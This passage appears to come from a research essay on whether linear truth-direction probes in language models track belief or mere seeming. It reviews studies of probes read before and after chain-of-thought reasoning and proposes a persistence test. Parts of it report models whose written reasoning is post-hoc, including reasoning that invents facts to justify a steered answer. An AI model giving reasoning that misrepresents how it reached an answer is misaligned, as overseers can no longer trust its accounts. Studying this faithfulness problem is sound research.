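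The model's own earlier text is harder to control for. Once it has written "the ball costs 5 cents", the sentence "The ball costs 10 cents" contradicts that text, so a direction that encoded agreement with earlier text would put it on the false side. One solution is to supply only the method (subtract the difference from the total and halve what is left), without mentioning 5 or 10 cents. Another is to supply a faulty derivation of 15 cents that the model rejects when asked. If "15 cents" then moves to the true side, the direction probably encodes agreement with the text.

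### Misconceptions and inference-time intervention

No published study appears to have followed a tempting falsehood through all three points. In the oldest related work, *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that can lead people and models to repeat misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They trained linear probes on the outputs of attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. The best probe distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy. The probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's written answers, so the model evidently held information it wasn't using.

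Their intervention shifts the outputs of selected heads while the model writes:

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the head's truth direction, σ is how widely the head's outputs vary along it, and α sets the strength. On Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

Later results are more modest or involve a trade-off. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) found that stronger intervention made answers less informative. This matters because a model can avoid repeating a misconception by saying very little. *LinEAS* (2025) used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, where a model can't be vague. With 1,024 training examples, steering raised accuracy by up to almost 5% on one version and 7% on the other. When Ying and colleagues steered a model along their most general truth direction, its preference for correct answers fell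 slightly.

The intervention fits the belief reading if a model that repeats a misconception already disbelieves it. But it doesn't show whether the misconception still looks true to the model, because Li and colleagues trained their probes on misconceptions labelled false. In the two-coordinate example, suppose that half the false training statements are rejected misconceptions at (1, −1). The average false statement is then at (0, −1), and the mass-mean direction becomes (1, 2). A rejected misconception now scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is closer to ordinary falsehoods at −3 than to truths at 3, whereas before it lay halfway between them. The misconception looks as true as it did before, but training on these labels gives appearance less weight. A persistence test should therefore leave such statements out of the training data.

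### Probes before and after written reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-no question. They computed a mass-mean direction from "no" answers to "yes" answers and measured activations along it at the colon after "Let's think step by step", before the model had written any reasoning.

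The direction predicted the final answer with a score of at least 0.98 for anachronisms and social norms, on the ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5. It scored between 0.81 and 0.96 for sports, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning generally helped most on logical deduction, so the models' answers on that task were probably not fixed before the reasoning began. Adding the direction while a model reasoned often reversed its answer, and the reasoning sometimes included a made-up fact that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

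Models did not always keep their early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half its answers about anachronisms. In these cases the early signal favoured one answer and the model gave another, but the researchers didn't read the same direction again afterwards. Doing so would have been close to a persistence test, except that the model would be abandoning a correct answer.

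Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, probed two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, throughout their reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probes could predict the final answer almost from the start, well before another model could predict it from the written reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved gradually. The models backtracked or announced a sudden realization almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a great deal.

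These shifts look like changes of mind, which is encouraging for tracking belief. But Boppana and colleagues trained the probes to predict the model's final answer, so nothing in the training required them to register an answer that still looked right after the model had dropped it. Their successful probes also combined activations from many tokens, while linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance. A truth direction read at an arbitrary token in a long chain of reasoning may therefore miss the model's current verdict, and presenting the complete statement again for each reading is safer.

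Other probes predict whether an answer will be correct. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes can do this from activations before the model has written an intermediate answer. Some of what they detect may only be how hard the question is. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in the reasoning did little to improve predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The persistence score avoids confusing difficulty with correctness because it compares answers to the same question.

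In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) steered models towards correct answers using a separate direction for each question, rather than a general truth direction. They copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run in which the same model had to answer at once, and recorded which ones produced the correct answer. They then built each question's direction from the successful activations minus half the average of the unsuccessful ones. Turning the model's last activation towards this direction raised average accuracy across 25 tasks from 46% to 85% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 69% for written reasoning.

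When the researchers averaged these directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, so whatever helped was specific to each question. They had used the correct answers to choose the activations, and some of the directions may have encoded the answer itself, such as "48", rather than whether a statement was true. Similarly, after a derivation, a model could represent "5 cents" in its activations without yet representing "The ball costs 10 cents" as false.

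### Judging an argument apart from its conclusion

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) comes closest to finding persistence. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, although it looks wrong. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. People tend to confuse validity with truth, and so do models. The table gives the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

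| Argument | Immediate answer (%) | After written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the bias by averaging the advantage that a true conclusion gives to valid arguments and the advantage that a false one gives to invalid arguments. For immediate answers, the average is (39.1 + 30.5) / 2 = 34.8 percentage points. Written reasoning cut it to 9.6 points. In Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21.3 to 1.4 points.

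They then computed a validity direction from arguments that the model called valid or invalid, and a truth direction from single statements that it called true or false. In these two models the cosine between the two directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. Directions for two unrelated distinctions, such as that between harmful and harmless requests, were much less similar to the validity direction. Across all ten models tested, reasoning greatly reduced the bias but made no significant difference to the similarity between the validity and truth directions. Adding the truth direction could still reverse judgements of validity after the model had reasoned.

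So the models kept a connection between "true" and "valid" that mostly no longer affected their answers. We would expect this if a true conclusion still made an argument look good to a model that had learned to check it. But the result is an average over many arguments and doesn't show where any one argument lay after the model had rejected it. The researchers also defined both directions by the model's own answers and read them just before it answered, so the shared part could be a readiness to endorse whatever the question was about.

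Their materials would allow a better test that involves no arithmetic. Researchers could choose invalid arguments that a model at first calls valid and let it reason until it reaches the right verdict. They could then check whether "This argument is valid" still scores higher for these arguments than for invalid ones the model classified correctly from the start.

### What would weaken the test

A low persistence score would be hard to interpret if the probe didn't work on such problems. Poulis and colleagues' probes had difficulty with multi-step sums, and the bat-and-ball problem requires a subtraction and a division. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar limit in work by Cencerrado and colleagues, whose probe predicted, before a model answered, whether it would get trivia questions right, but had more difficulty with mathematics. The researcher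 should first confirm that the probe separates right from wrong answers on versions of the problems without a trap.

Even with a good probe, a low score would not refute the view that the direction encodes seemings, because "10 cents" may stop looking right once the model has worked through the algebra. A high score would be more informative, provided that the model's answer about three balls showed it had rejected the statement.

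Different layers may also classify the same statement differently. Even for simple facts, Poulis and colleagues found that the directions in early and late layers differ considerably. "The ball costs 10 cents" could lie on the true side in a middle layer and on the false side in a later one. The middle layer might encode a seeming that the later layer overrides, or only an unfinished calculation. To tell these apart, researchers could weaken the earlier signal after the model has derived the answer. If the model then rejected 10 cents more confidently, the signal was still inclining it to accept that answer, as Sosa's account of seemings requires. If nothing changed, the signal was probably a stage in the calculation that later layers no longer used.

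The added text is the hardest problem to solve. Even random characters changed the output of Schouten and colleagues' probes, so a change after the derivation might reflect the new context rather than a revised verdict. The controls reduce this problem but can't remove it, because the model's input at the second and third points always includes text that was absent at the first.

Comparing a model at different stages of training lets researchers keep the text the same while the model's answer changes. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested OLMo 3 models at different stages on 200 variants of each of several problems like the bat-and-ball problem, where the intuitive answer is 10 cents and the correct one is 5 cents. The 32-billion-parameter model switched back and forth between the intuitive answer and the correct one, while the 7-billion-parameter model mostly kept to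 10 cents. The experiment measured only the answers, but researchers could fit a new probe at each stage and use it to score the same sentence after the same problem. If "The ball costs 10 cents" still scored well above "The ball costs 15 cents" in a version that reliably answered 5 cents, the context could not be the reason.
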